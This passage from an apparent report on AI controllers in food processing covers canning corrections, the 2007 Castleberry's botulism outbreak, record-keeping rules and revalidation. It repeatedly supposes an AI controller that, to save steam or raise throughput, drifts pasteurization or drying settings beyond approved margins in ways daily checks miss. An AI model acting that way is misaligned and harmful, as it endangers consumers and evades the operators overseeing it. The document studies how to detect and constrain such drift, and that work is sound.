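where t_H is the length of the equivalent process at the new, higher temperature. Here it gives 3,600/80, or 45 minutes. If the food follows the retort without delay and z is 10 °C, the drop was 1.25 °C and the new temperature is 1.25 °C above normal. The retort thus overshoots by as much as it fell short. The hot minutes count for 1.33 normal minutes each and the cold ones for 0.75, which averages slightly more than one, so the batch again ends up a little overcooked. The vessel's temperature limit is most likely to force a longer cook when the drop comes late in the process.

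#### Why a fixed rule is easier to trust than an optimiser

Both the correction rules and an AI controller can change a cook without waiting for a person, but only the AI controller can use a small saving in one batch as the starting point for the next. NumeriCAL calculates each batch from that batch's temperatures and a stored recipe, so the ten-thousandth batch gets the same treatment as the first if the conditions are the same. The process could drift as the imaginary dairy's did only if somebody edited the recipe or the target lethality.

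A fixed rule is also easier to check. An expert can take the temperature chart, repeat the calculation and get the same cooking time. Simpson and colleagues work out the equivalent times and temperatures for each product beforehand, from tests of how heat penetrates the container, so the software selects from a curve those tests already support. An optimiser that could also vary the thickness of the sauce or how the can is filled would depart from that curve, and nothing in its calculation would show that it had.

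Like learned models, fixed rules are reliable only if the food behaves as it did in the tests. Suppose a solid food starts at 50 °C and should reach an F0 of 6 minutes after about an hour at 121.1 °C. If a change of ingredients makes it heat 10% more slowly, a standard heating curve gives an F0 of only about 4.1 minutes, but the program would still display 6. Each of AmeriQual's retorts had a separate chart recorder, which staff checked against a mercury thermometer, but that check could reveal only an error in the retort's temperature, not slow-heating food.

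Food Engineering describes NumeriCAL as accepted by FDA and the US Department of Agriculture but doesn't explain what evidence the agencies wanted. FDA also accepted the controller's record as the operator's log. With correction software, a canner can avoid the reprocessing or expert evaluation described earlier, because experts have established the alternative processes in advance. The industry seems to have adopted the more precise methods slowly. In 2008, Simpson and colleagues still described the full extension to 80 minutes as common practice throughout the industry.

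### The 2007 Castleberry's outbreak

In 2007, hot dog chili sauce from the Castleberry's cannery in Augusta, Georgia, caused the first botulism outbreak from US-made canned food in 33 years. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017* counts ten patients in five states, although investigators could not definitively link two of them to the sauce. Leftovers from one home contained about 4,000 mouse lethal doses of toxin per gram, each enough to kill half the mice given it.

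The dates below come mainly from *A Cannery Out of Control with Botulism and Bankruptcy as the Result* and *FDA Botulism Report*, both by the food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler, and from *Opening Statement* (Lischewski, 2008), the cannery chief executive's testimony to Congress.

| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The cannery produces a lot in which FDA later finds toxin |
| 7 July | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learns that two siblings in Texas are critically ill |
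| 11 July | Indiana reports a married couple with suspected botulism |
| 17 July | CDC gives FDA the production dates and times |
| 18 July | The company begins sending recall bulletins to retailers |
| 10 August | FDA issues its inspection findings |
| 17 September | The plant reopens without the affected line |

The under-heating of the May lot therefore went unnoticed for 60 days, and it was discovered because people got sick, not through the plant's instruments or records. The underlying faults may have existed for longer. The company first recalled ten products, and eventually more than 90, covering two years of production. A wide recall is partly a precaution, so this does not show that the retorts under-heated food for two years.

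FDA inspectors found several faults, quoted in Marler Clark's *The 2007 Castleberry Botulism Outbreak*. The retorts lacked accurate temperature recorders. A cooling-water valve could leak into a retort during processing. The condensate bleeder, an opening that drains water as steam condenses, had no automatic alarm, and staff did not check it often enough. USA Today obtained an FDA report that also mentioned broken alarms on two cookers, according to barfblog's *Management problems cited in botulism case*. Earlier FDA inspections had missed the problems. The same report criticised "poor maintenance" and managers who did not correct continuing faults, according to Marler Clark's *FDA Report Blasts Castleberry's Botulism Plant*.

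Water can collect at the bottom of a steam retort and cover the lowest cans, which then stay cooler than the steam around the thermometer. If that happened here, even an accurate recorder could have produced a normal chart. The inspection findings do not show which fault caused the under-processing. Lischewski told Congress that the company and its experts had identified the cause, but he did not name it in his opening statement.

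No AI controller was involved. The faults were in valves, recorders, alarms and maintenance, and any AI controller would have depended on the same equipment. Correction software like AmeriQual's would have calculated the wrong lethality from a false temperature reading, and it would not have detected cans sitting in cool water unless it had a sensor near them. Monitoring steam use might have worked better, because a retort needs extra steam to heat water that leaks in. Before restarting the affected line, the company planned to review additional control systems that could provide "more robust" operation and monitoring.

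At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Contaminated Food* (2008), subcommittee chairman Bart Stupak also called the president of New Era Canning, a small Michigan company, after botulism bacteria turned up in its food. Stupak wanted to know how the bacteria had survived sterilization there and at Castleberry's. His statement gives no cause for the New Era failure and mentions no controller, so the case offers little evidence about drift.

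Stupak listed eleven food-safety failures from the previous 18 months and linked only one, the canned chili, to a failed sterilization process. Several of the others involved spinach, lettuce or tomatoes, which people often eat raw, so monitoring temperatures in a factory could not have prevented them.

### What the missing numbers would have to show

Suppliers publish case studies of installations that worked, so a dryer controller that the customer switched off after a month is unlikely to appear in one. Outbreak investigations have the opposite bias, because they cover only failures serious enough for doctors to notice. Neither source includes data on how many plants use AI controllers, how many hours those controllers have run or how often one has moved a process too close to a limit, so it is impossible to calculate a failure rate or compare AI with ordinary control.

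Counting illnesses is also a poor way to detect under-heating. Castleberry's recalled tens of millions of cans, and investigators linked eight illnesses to them, fewer than one per million cans. Most of those cans were probably heated enough, but even an under-heated can causes illness only if spores were present, survived and grew. A supplier's statement that no customer has had an outbreak is therefore weak evidence of safety.

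Labs cites a McKinsey article reporting that 10% of industrial plants use AI to describe, predict or inform process decisions. Most of these uses are presumably advisory. Among plants that have instruments, only 70% of the instruments are properly calibrated and catalogued. These survey figures cover industry in general, and food plants may do better with their safety thermometers, which regulators inspect. If they don't, many AI controllers would be relying on instruments that nobody has recently checked.

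A plant like AmeriQual could contribute a lot of evidence by publishing counts from its retorts. At 120 loads a day and 250 working days a year, AmeriQual would process 30,000 loads a year. If an independent check of every load found none under-processed, the true rate of under-processing would probably be below one in 10,000. The plant could learn more from the loads in which the software had to correct a temperature drop, because those loads test the software. If there were 300 such loads and all reached their target lethality, the failure rate for corrections could still be as high as 1%.

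## What audit logs and inspections can establish

A canner could take such counts from the time and temperature records that US rules require it to keep for every process. Other food makers have similar duties. These records can show whether a process met its limits on a particular day. To reveal drift caused by an AI controller, they must also include each setting the controller changed and the limits in force at the time, and someone must compare them over several weeks.

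### What food law requires plants to record

Under the US canning regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, operators enter each reading when they observe it and sign or initial the form. The entries include the food's initial temperature, the processing time and the readings from the indicating thermometer and the recorder. Records of any process that falls short of the schedule also go into a separate deviation file. For each thermometer, the canner records the date and result of every accuracy test, the size of any adjustment and the date of the next test. The canner keeps these records for at least three years.

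Most other food plants follow a general regulation, eCFR's *Requirements Applying to Records That Must Be Established and Maintained*, which requires accurate, indelible records made at the time of the activity and kept for at least two years. The records must contain the actual measured values. A checkbox marked "limit met" would not show drift from 74.0 °C to 71.8 °C, because it would be ticked for both.

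FDA's regulation on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to only some of these plants. *How Digitalization Supports Pasteurization Recordkeeping* (Wesstrom, 2026) describes it as the standard that makes electronic records as trustworthy as paper, though Wesstrom works for Endress+Hauser, an instrument maker that has an interest in plants giving up paper. Recorders built to meet Part 11 provide electronic signatures and an audit trail of what users and the process did. According to the rules in FAOLEX's *Thermally Processed Low-Acid Foods Packaged in Hermetically Sealed Containers*, canners and dietary supplement makers must comply with Part 11 if they keep electronic records. The general food regulation exempts its records from Part 11 unless another law that is subject to Part 11 also requires them. A cannery with an AI-controlled retort therefore needs a Part 11 system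 for its electronic records, but a bakery with an AI-controlled oven usually doesn't.

### Electronic records in dairies

Dairies have their own criteria in section V of the milk ordinance's Appendix H, where FDA explains why electronic records need more safeguards than paper charts. Staff can see, hold and sign a paper chart, and its pen is connected almost directly to the sensor. Electronic data passes through several computers and programs, and a fault or update in any of them could affect the record.

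The system must store each required pasteurization variable at least every five seconds and record every diversion of milk, however short. Operators identify themselves with a unique code, card or biometric scan at every change of operator and at least once every 24 hours. The data goes into write-once storage, so no one can erase an entry later. The dairy also makes daily backups and has batteries that can run the recording computers for 20 minutes.

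If a system or communication failure could have made a record invalid, the software must automatically attach a report of the failure to every affected record. FDA does not accept a separate error log, because someone has to work out how the failure affected each record. Suppose the imaginary dairy's network fails from 02:10 to 02:14 and the software fills the gap with the last temperature it received. With a separate log, the manager reviewing that night's records would see four minutes of steady temperature and have no reason to doubt them. The attached report shows the manager that those temperatures are not real measurements. The rule covers only lost data, so it does not require a report when a thermometer reads too high or an AI controller lowers a setpoint.

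When a dairy installs such a system, staff check its reports by eye for seven consecutive days. If the dairy wrote the software itself, the programmer and the person responsible for the system must be different people. The dairy must also keep a written record of later updates and investigate any that affect the accuracy of the reports. Wisconsin DATCP turned these criteria into a checklist for its inspectors and dairies in May 2026.

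Wisconsin DATCP's *Reconciliation Procedures for Missing or Incomplete Pasteurization Records* (2022) recommends that a dairy with missing records hold the milk while it assesses the risk. The dairy checks that the pasteurizer's safety controls work and looks for back-up data, which does not have to be part of the legal record. It may sell the milk if it can verify that the milk is safe. Otherwise, its options include discarding the milk or using it in processed cheese, which gets another heat treatment. An AI controller's log could serve as back-up data if the dairy can show that the logged readings were accurate.

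The criteria do not cover the electronic control of pasteurization, and they do not require a record of the heating setpoint or who chose it. A dairy could therefore meet all of them without having a record of why its milk was being heated to lower temperatures.

### What to record when an AI controller changes a setting

The table shows an example of a fuller log entry for the imaginary dairy. The AI controller started at 74.0 °C on 7 September and has just made its eighth weekly reduction.

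| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 November 2026, 06:00:05 |
| Line and product | Pasteurizer 2, whole milk, lot 1102-A |
| Changed by | AI-STEAM-02 (software) |
| Operator on duty | 417 |
| Model version | 3.4, with fingerprint of the model file |
| Model inputs | Milk inlet temperature, flow, steam price, production target |
| Control thermometer | 73.3 °C; tested 14 September, next test due 14 December |
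| Independent thermometer | 73.2 °C; tested 14 September, next test due 14 December |
| Old setpoint | 73.3 °C |
| Requested setpoint | 73.2 °C |
| Applied setpoint | 73.2 °C |
| Distance to critical limit (71.7 °C) | 1.5 °C |
| Last setpoint approved by a person | 74.0 °C on 7 September |
| Constraints in force | Setpoint from 73.0 to 76.0 °C, version 5 |
| Safety layer | Request accepted |

The controller has its own identity, as CISA recommends, so that reviewers can tell its decisions from those of the operator on duty. If it logged in with an operator's account, its changes would be recorded under that person's name.

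The log needs separate fields for requested and applied setpoints. When the drift reaches the clamp at 73.0 °C, the applied setpoint stops falling, but the controller may continue to request 72.9 °C, then 72.8 °C. An inspector who saw only the applied values could conclude that the drift had ended, when only the clamp was stopping the setpoint from falling further. The log can also use the public health computer's status signals to record when that computer blocks a request. If the controller requests that a pump be on and the pump's output stays off, the computer has blocked the request.

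The entry includes the constraints because people can change them. If an engineer lowers the clamp to 72.5 °C, the log must also record the change, the engineer's name, and the reason. Otherwise, someone reading the log a year later might compare an old decision with a limit that did not yet apply.

A version number is enough to identify a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning can change many times under the same version number. The fingerprint distinguishes these changed models because it is a short code calculated from the whole model file, and in practice it changes whenever any value in the file does. The dairy also has to keep a copy of the model for each fingerprint, or the code will refer to a model that no longer exists.

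### Finding eight weeks of drift

By 2 November, the dairy has eight weeks of daily reports, and every one is compliant. At one reading every five seconds, they contain almost a million temperatures, far too many for anyone to read. If the dairy stores the setpoint with each reading, a short database query can summarise them by week:

```sql
SELECT date_trunc('week', recorded_at) AS week,
       AVG(setpoint)                   AS mean_setpoint,
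       AVG(setpoint) - 74.0            AS change_from_approved,
       COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE temperature < 71.7)

AS readings_below_limit
FROM   pasteurizer_log
WHERE  line = 2
  AND  flow_state = 'forward'
  AND  recorded_at >= '2026-09-07'
  AND  recorded_at <  '2026-11-09'
GROUP  BY week
ORDER  BY week;
```

Run at the end of that week, it would return these results, with every other week left out here:

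| Week starting | Mean setpoint | Change from approved setpoint | Readings below 71.7 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | 74.0 °C | 0.0 °C | 0 |
| 21 September | 73.8 °C | −0.2 °C | 0 |
| 5 October | 73.6 °C | −0.4 °C | 0 |
| 19 October | 73.4 °C | −0.6 °C | 0 |
| 2 November | 73.2 °C | −0.8 °C | 0 |

The daily reports check the values in the last column, which never change. The drift is in the column before it. The 74.0 in the query has to stay fixed, like the reference value of a control chart. A second query could add up the setpoint changes by identity. It would give −0.8 °C for AI-STEAM-02 and zero for every employee, so no person made any part of the reduction.

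### Review before release, inspections and yearly audits

A trained manager at a US cannery must review each day's records within one working day and before the food ships. The US Department of Agriculture's canning rule for meat and poultry (reproduced by FindLaw) has the same one-day deadline. For other meat plants, *Pre-Shipment Record Review Options for Small Processors* describes reviewing the whole day's records at the end of the day as more efficient than the original idea of reviewing each product's records on the loading dock.

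Review before release can keep an under-heated lot from reaching customers, but it is poor at finding drift because the reviewer sees one day at a time, and the dairy's setpoint falls by an average of only 0.014 °C a day. The dairy could fix this by borrowing FDA's rule on anomalies and adding a line to each daily report, such as "setpoint 0.8 °C below last approved value". The reviewer would then see the accumulated change without running a query.

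Government inspectors look further back but read only a sample. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food Manufacturers* tells them to pick at most seven production days at random from the previous 90, unless they have already found signs of a health hazard. They look for deviations the plant missed, incomplete entries and missing signatures. If the records look unreliable, they may go back as far as three years. Some experienced investigators choose records from times when record keeping is most likely to fail, such as night shifts and the days before a holiday. They also read the deviation file for clues. FDA's inspection form for canneries tells investigators to look for changes in starch, which can alter how heat penetrates the food.

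A random sample of seven days out of 90 has an 8% chance of including a bad day if there is only one, and a 57% chance of including at least one if there are ten. The sample is better at revealing slow drift, because the seven days typically span about 68 of the 90, and in 68 days the dairy's setpoint would fall by almost 1 °C. An inspector who put the seven average temperatures in date order could see the decline. But inspectors following the guide would check each record against the requirements, and seven compliant days would pass.

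Audits can also miss drift because of their timing. The dairy's setpoint takes 23 weeks to fall to the legal minimum. If drift starts at a random point between yearly audits, an auditor has a 44% chance of visiting during those weeks. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA to inspect high-risk US plants only once every three years, and an inspector on that schedule has a 15% chance. A yearly auditor can still ask useful questions that a daily reviewer has no time for, such as who may change the clamp and whether anyone has ever run the trend query. But the dairy would be more likely to find the drift by running the query every week.

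### What FDA has found in plants' records

FDA's warning letter *Baldwin Richardson Foods Pennsauken, LLC* (2024) shows how an electronic record can look compliant without proving that the process stayed within its limits. The New Jersey plant fills bottles with shelf-stable almond milk under sterile conditions. Its filed process set a maximum air flow through certain sterile filters, but its monitoring software had only a minimum. The software produced one reading for several hours of production and marked it "Pass". If an AI controller had pushed the air flow well above the maximum, the record would still have shown "Pass". This is a good reason for a log to contain the measured values and the limits, not only a verdict.

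The investigators also found that the temperature of the drying air appeared to be consistently below its critical limit while the plant was applying caps to one lot, and that nobody treated this as a deviation. One printed chart covered so many hours that the investigators couldn't tell when its spikes had occurred. The plant made the lot on 17 May 2024 and shipped it between 18 and 21 May, but did not finish reviewing the monitoring data until 10 June. When FDA inspected the plant again in October 2025, several of its observations were repeats, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*.

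Some records omit a critical factor. Food Safety News' *FDA warning letter manufacturer of low acid canned food products* (2015) describes a canner that did not record the rotation speed of its retort, either electronically or by hand. Rotation stirs the food and helps heat reach the middle of the can. If an AI controller had slowed the rotation to save electricity, the time and temperature records would have looked the same.

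In other cases, the evidence was in the records but the plant did not act on it. FDA's *Kaltec Food Packaging Inc* (2018) reports that investigators found that a black bean sauce maker's filling temperatures were too low on five dates over almost seven months. The company's batch record form also gave a different temperature requirement from the expert's process letter, so anyone who checked a reading against the form used the wrong value. A dairy's trend query would fail in the same way if someone replaced its 74.0 with a lower number.

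These letters cover plants where FDA found serious violations, so they don't show how common such problems are. They also reveal little about deliberate falsification. The Baldwin Richardson letter doesn't allege that anyone invented data, but it shows how hard a typed entry can be to interpret. After a bottle cap failed a tightness test, the quality manager said the failing value was a typing error. The plant repeated the test and took no other action. It could not have blamed a typing error if the instrument had sent its result straight to the database.

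Write-once storage prevents people from altering an entry later, but the first entry may already be false. An auditor can look for copied data, because genuine readings taken every five seconds will not show identical random fluctuations on two different days. That check would miss invented readings with realistic random variation, which software can produce easily.

### What a complete log can still miss

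A log repeats the errors of its sensors. If the dairy's thermometer reads 0.5 °C high, the logged temperatures will be 0.5 °C too high, even in write-once storage. Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* summarises a 2013 case in which FDA objected to the accuracy of a digital thermometer that a Wisconsin plant used as the reference for several sterilizing systems.

Once someone discovers such an error, though, the log helps to determine which food it affected. Suppose a quarterly test at the end of week 22 shows that the dairy's thermometer reads 0.5 °C high, and the previous test found no error. Any milk with a reading below 72.2 °C may have been under-heated. The log shows that the setpoint fell to 72.2 °C at the end of week 18, so the dairy can concentrate on the last four weeks instead of all 13 since the previous test, although customers will already have drunk much of that milk.

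Automated trend reviews, such as the weekly query or a control chart, remove the need for someone to look for drift, but someone must still respond to the alerts. An energy manager who is pleased with the lower steam bill may not act on them, so the dairy should send them to someone who is responsible for food safety and can switch the AI controller back to a fixed setpoint.

Another weakness of logs is that they record what a model did but not why. To investigate a decision, an engineer can load the stored model and rerun it on the logged inputs. If the model outputs 73.2 °C again, the log and the stored model are consistent, and the engineer can then change one input at a time. If entering last week's steam price raises the output to 73.3 °C, the logged price probably led to the lower temperature.

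A replay works only if the log includes everything the model used, such as the last ten seconds of readings for the network in the egg cooker. A network of that size has only several thousand internal numbers, so a dairy could easily store a copy every hour. Language models are harder to replay because developers usually build some randomness into their answers, as CISA notes. Even a perfect replay cannot show whether the decision was good, since a model that has learned to give up the safety margin will do so again in the replay. It also does not show what in the training led to that behaviour. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are adequate for industrial control.

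How far a plant can trust a log also depends on what writes it. If the AI controller writes the only log, a single software fault can change a setting and lose the record of the change. The dairy can guard against this by having the local controller record every setpoint it receives, on a computer that neither the AI controller nor its supplier can write to. A setpoint that appears in only one record would suggest that an entry is missing from the other. Comparing the records would not expose a faulty thermometer if both took their temperatures from it.

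## Expert and regulatory guidance on revalidating a process that keeps changing

Even with a log of every setting an AI controller has chosen, someone has to decide which settings amount to a new process. A controller that adjusts a line every minute makes 1,440 changes a day, and the plant would need fresh scientific evidence for each one if every change created a new process. If no change did, the imaginary dairy would be running the same validated process at 71.7 °C as at 74 °C.

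Revalidation is difficult partly because it involves two kinds of evidence. Scientists test whether certain temperatures, times and flows kill the bacteria, and engineers test whether the software keeps the line at those settings. A new version of the software makes the engineers' tests out of date, but the scientists' tests remain valid as long as something other than the software keeps the line within the settings those tests covered.

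### Changes that US law recognises

The most specific rule is the federal regulation for canners on changes to a scheduled process, reproduced by California's health department (CDPH, 2006). Before intentionally lowering the retort temperature or the food's initial temperature, or shortening the process, a canner must have a qualified scientific authority substantiate the change. The same applies to a new recipe, a new container or a change to any other condition "basic to the adequacy" of the process. The authority may substantiate the change by telephone if written verification follows. The canner must send FDA a full description within 30 days of first using the changed process.

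That wording is 20 years old but probably still applies. FDA's *Emergency Permit Control Regulations; Technical Amendments* (2016) updated form numbers and addresses and removed expired dates. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 8* contains the same rule for investigators.

A canner may raise the temperature or lengthen the time without an expert's prior approval, but must file the change as a scheduled process if it becomes routine. Many canners run slightly above the scheduled process to absorb small fluctuations. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 9* calls this an operating process and does not require canners to file it. Suppose the scheduled temperature is 121.1 °C and a plant runs its retorts at 122.0 °C. An AI controller that gradually lowered the retort temperature to 121.1 °C would remove 19% of the lethality delivered each minute. The scheduled process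 would not have changed, so the canner would have no duty under this rule to consult an expert or tell FDA.

If the controller went below 121.1 °C without anyone intending to change the process, the shortfall would still be a deviation, and the canner would have to deal with the batch as described earlier. The main difference from an intentional change is that the expert would become involved after the food was cooked instead of before.

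An expert cannot approve each adjustment as it happens, so a controller that is allowed to vary the process needs advance approval for a set of settings. The regulations seem to allow this. CustomsMobile's *Establishing scheduled processes* reproduces a section requiring the expert to provide for the "type, range, and combination of variations" in commercial production. Its examples are seasons, crop varieties and suppliers, but a controller's adjustments are also variations in production. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 10* adds that the written process should state maximum or minimum values for critical factors.

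A controller can also violate a scheduled process without changing the retort's settings. The rule reproduced by GovInfo (2024) requires canners to check that the food's starting temperature is no lower than the schedule allows. If an AI controller delayed some loads to even out steam demand, the filled cans would cool while they waited, and the usual retort time and temperature might no longer be enough.

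FDA does not approve process authorities or the processes that canners file, and it does not keep a list of process authorities. According to its inspection guide, the regulations govern the result of process authorities' work rather than their qualifications. Process authorities need expertise in heat treatment, so a canner with an AI controller may need a second expert who can judge whether the software will stay within the approved settings.

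Most other foods come under a broader rule, reproduced in the eCFR. The plant must validate again whenever a change to a control measure "could impact" whether the measure will control the hazard. The rule doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering a temperature, or between intended and unintended changes. A specially qualified person, who may be an employee, performs or oversees the validation. The plant must also reanalyse its whole food safety plan at least every three years, which is too seldom to catch the dairy's 23-week drift. A significant change that could create or increase a hazard requires an earlier reanalysis, normally completed before the change takes effect.

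The rule allows up to 90 days for validation if the plant needs real production to show that a control works as designed. The period starts when the plant first produces the food, so it would usually have expired long before a plant added AI to an existing line. A longer period requires a written justification. Richard Stier, the food scientist who wrote the IFT column on validation, doubts that a food-safety team would be comfortable using even the 90 days. A separate rule, eCFR's *Validation, Verification, Reassessment*, requires meat and poultry plants to validate their HACCP plans.

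Because of the word "could", installing an AI controller that is able to reach untested settings is a change that requires validation, even if the controller has not yet changed a setting. If separate logic confines the controller to tested settings, its adjustments could not weaken control of the hazard, and the plant would need new evidence only when someone altered that logic or the product. This is an interpretation. Neither FDA nor the main food-safety certification schemes appear to have published a statement in 2026 on which changes by an AI controller require revalidation.

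The 2008 Codex Alimentarius guidelines contain similar advice. Besides the changes in recipe, time and temperature mentioned earlier, their reasons for considering revalidation include new technology likely to have a decisive effect on the hazard, and a control failure whose cause nobody can find.

### A dryer in which hotter air kills fewer bacteria

Suppose a plant dries chopped onion on a moving belt and relies on the dryer to kill *Salmonella*. An AI controller sets the temperature and humidity of the air. While the onion is damp, evaporation keeps it far cooler than the air. Humid air slows evaporation, so the onion stays warmer.

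The plant has validated drying at 90 °C with 150 g of water vapour per kilogram of dry air, and at these settings the onion stays damp for 30 minutes. The table gives estimates for the damp stage at other settings, assuming a z-value of 7 °C and a drying speed proportional to the difference between the air and onion temperatures.

| Air temperature | Water vapour per kg of dry air | Onion temperature | Damp stage | Killing effect |
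|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 150 g | 61.2 °C | 36 min | 110% |
| 90 °C | 150 g | 61.4 °C | 30 min | 100% |
| 95 °C | 150 g | 61.7 °C | 26 min | 93% |
| 90 °C | 100 g | 55.4 °C | 25 min | 11% |
| 95 °C | 100 g | 55.8 °C | 22 min | 11% |

Raising the air temperature from 90 to 95 °C warms the onion by only 0.3 °C and shortens the damp stage by four minutes, so fewer bacteria die. Lowering the humidity has a much larger effect. Hot, dry air cuts the damp stage from 30 minutes to 22, so a controller rewarded for throughput would tend to shift toward those conditions. If the validated settings achieved five tenfold reductions in bacteria, the hot, dry settings would achieve about 0.6.

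The estimate excludes any *Salmonella* killed after the onion has dried. The onion is hotter by then, but the bacteria also survive heat much better in dry food, so the plant would need tests before it could rely on that stage to kill them.

Exempting higher temperatures from prior approval is reasonable for a retort, because hotter steam kills more spores. In this dryer, the same exemption would allow a harmful change without prior approval. A plant like this would instead fall under the broader rule on anything that could affect the hazard, which correctly includes that change.

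### Freezing the model and revalidating every update

The most cautious way to manage the dryer's controller is to freeze the model and treat each new version as a change. A frozen model without built-in randomness gives the same settings whenever it receives the same inputs, so test results remain true until somebody replaces the model. The process authority also has a specific version to approve.

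Engineers can sometimes revalidate an update without repeating every bacterial test. They can run the old and new versions on the past year's inputs and compare the settings each version outputs. If the new version stays within the tested settings and nothing else has changed, the evidence on *Salmonella* still applies. If it outputs settings outside them, such as 95 °C and 100 g, the plant has to run a new trial or reject the update.

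But a frozen model can still produce an untested process. Suppose the plant enters a production target higher than any used in the tests to fill a rush order. The model opens the vents, and the humidity falls to 100 g. The process has lost most of its killing effect, but a policy of revalidating updates would not require revalidation because nobody has updated the model.

Expensive revalidation also discourages updates. If the plant updated the model monthly and each update needed three days of trials, it would lose 36 production days a year. Managers might then keep an old model long after a new onion supplier or a worn fan had made it inaccurate. This would reduce drift caused by model updates but increase drift caused by changes in ingredients and equipment.

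### Validating a range and letting the controller move within it

The plant could instead validate a range, such as 85 to 95 °C and 140 to 180 g, and enforce it with a clamp outside the AI controller. A person, a frozen model or a learning model could then choose any settings within the range without new evidence. Canners already take a similar approach with minimum temperatures and times, and it focuses validation effort on the settings actually applied to the food.

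The plant has to find the worst combination in the range. At the lowest humidity, 140 g, the method used for the table gives an estimated 65% of the original killing effect at 95 °C and 74% at 85 °C. A team used to retorts would probably test the coolest air, 85 °C, at that humidity, but a successful test there would not show that the whole range was safe. The joint constraint used earlier for juice would help only if its formula included humidity.

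Testing several points guards against such a mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two settings tested at three levels each give nine combinations, while five settings give 243, or 729 trials with three repeats of each. Validating a range is therefore practical when the controller may vary only a few settings and the plant fixes the others, such as the depth of onion on the belt. A reliable model of how heat kills the bacteria can further reduce the number of trials, although the plant then has to validate the model too.

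An AI controller may also use a range differently from a person. Operators might run the dryer at 95 °C and 140 g for a few hours a year, whereas a controller that optimizes for throughput could stay there permanently. Data collected while people ran the dryer would mostly describe the middle of the range. The process therefore has to achieve the required reduction at the worst combination of settings, not just on average. If the plant requires five tenfold reductions at that combination, its usual settings will provide about 7.7.

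Tests at steady settings also don't show what happens when the controller switches rapidly between permitted values. The switching might leave the onion with an uneven temperature that no steady trial produced. The plant can include trials that swing between the extremes, or it can limit how fast the settings may change.

### Allowing the model to learn under an approved plan

The case for letting the model keep learning is that onions vary with the season and the dryer's filters clog and its fans wear out. A plan approved in advance would specify what the model may relearn, which tests each new version must pass and when the plant must return to an earlier version. Experts could then review the plan once instead of examining every update. US law has allowed such plans for medical devices since 2022, calling them predetermined change control plans, but food law has no equivalent.

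For the onion dryer, the plan could let the model relearn how quickly a new supplier's onions dry, but would not let it change the permitted range, its own objective or a sensor's calibration. Each night the plant would test the candidate version on recorded production days and on simulated faults, such as a humidity sensor that reads too high. The candidate would go into service only if it passed, and the plant would keep the previous version ready.

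This is a series of frozen models, each approved quickly and automatically. A model that changed itself every minute could not go through such tests, because the version in use would always be newer than the version tested.

Frequent updates also let more faulty versions past the tests. If 1% of updates were faulty but still passed, daily updates would put three or four faulty versions into service a year, and monthly updates about one every eight years. The clamp would still keep the air within the validated range, so a faulty version would mostly waste energy or spoil onions, but without a clamp it could leave *Salmonella* alive.

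For most food plants, a frozen model inside a validated range is probably the easiest arrangement to defend. Continued learning might save more energy, but the range and its clamp provide nearly all the protection for the food, whichever kind of model is used. No published trial appears to compare the three approaches on a food line, so this preference is based on reasoning.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

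Drug regulators have gone further than food regulators in choosing between frozen models and models that keep learning. Their rules do not apply to food plants, but they show how another industry with validated processes has approached this choice.

On 7 July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on adding an Annex 22 on AI to its good manufacturing practice guidelines, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains that the draft stated that manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models in critical applications. PharmTech (2026) describes these applications as those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An adaptive model keeps learning in use, and a probabilistic one can give different answers to the same input. If the onion dryer made a medicine, a continuously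 learning controller would not have met the draft guidance, even with a clamp around it.

According to GMP Publishing, many industry respondents objected to the draft and wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies. PharmTech also explains that the draft's tests are poorly suited to language models. For example, manufacturers would have to prove that test data were absent from the training data, which is difficult when only the developer knows what the training data contained. A plant that trains a small controller on its own dryer could meet that requirement fairly easily.

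The final text of Annex 22 may not keep the ban. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert opinion and evidence for that text. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models first among the topics. The compliance-software company Scilife reports that the inspectors' working group aims to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and that no adoption date is confirmed. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) suggests that the annex was still a draft in mid-November.

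GMP Compliance's *Change Control and (Re)Validation* explains that drug makers have also replaced regular revalidation with continued verification, except in some sterile manufacturing. In continued verification, the manufacturer keeps checking the process during production, which would suit a controller that makes continuous changes. But a food plant's heat treatment is more like sterile manufacturing, because tests on the finished product are unlikely to reveal a few surviving organisms. Even if the onion plant verified temperature and humidity continuously, it would still need an occasional trial to confirm that those conditions kill *Salmonella*.

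Deliberate changes still need to be validated even when a process is checked continuously. The same article describes an FDA warning letter to a company that, after receiving complaints about a product's viscosity, changed two ingredients without going through change control or validating the new process. An AI controller could cause the same problem by adjusting a recipe to keep a sauce's thickness constant.

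### Returning to ordinary control

Whether the model is frozen or keeps learning, a plant must also decide what to do when the controller performs badly. The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the system's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation.

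The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so the onion plant would have to choose its own. It might switch back to fixed settings of 90 °C and 150 g if the humidity stayed below 140 g for one minute, or if an independent sensor measured the onion as 1 °C cooler than the model predicted. The plant needs to validate the fixed settings too, and should test the switch to them, because the belt keeps moving while the air becomes humid again.

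The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. Running the dryer on its fixed settings for one shift a month would keep operators in practice and show that the fallback still works.

The plant also has to decide where to put the human intervention points mentioned earlier. If the controller acts every minute and each action needs approval, an operator would get 480 requests in an eight-hour shift and would soon stop reading them. Human judgement is more useful for deciding whether to change the range, the objective or the model, or whether to return to AI control after a fallback.

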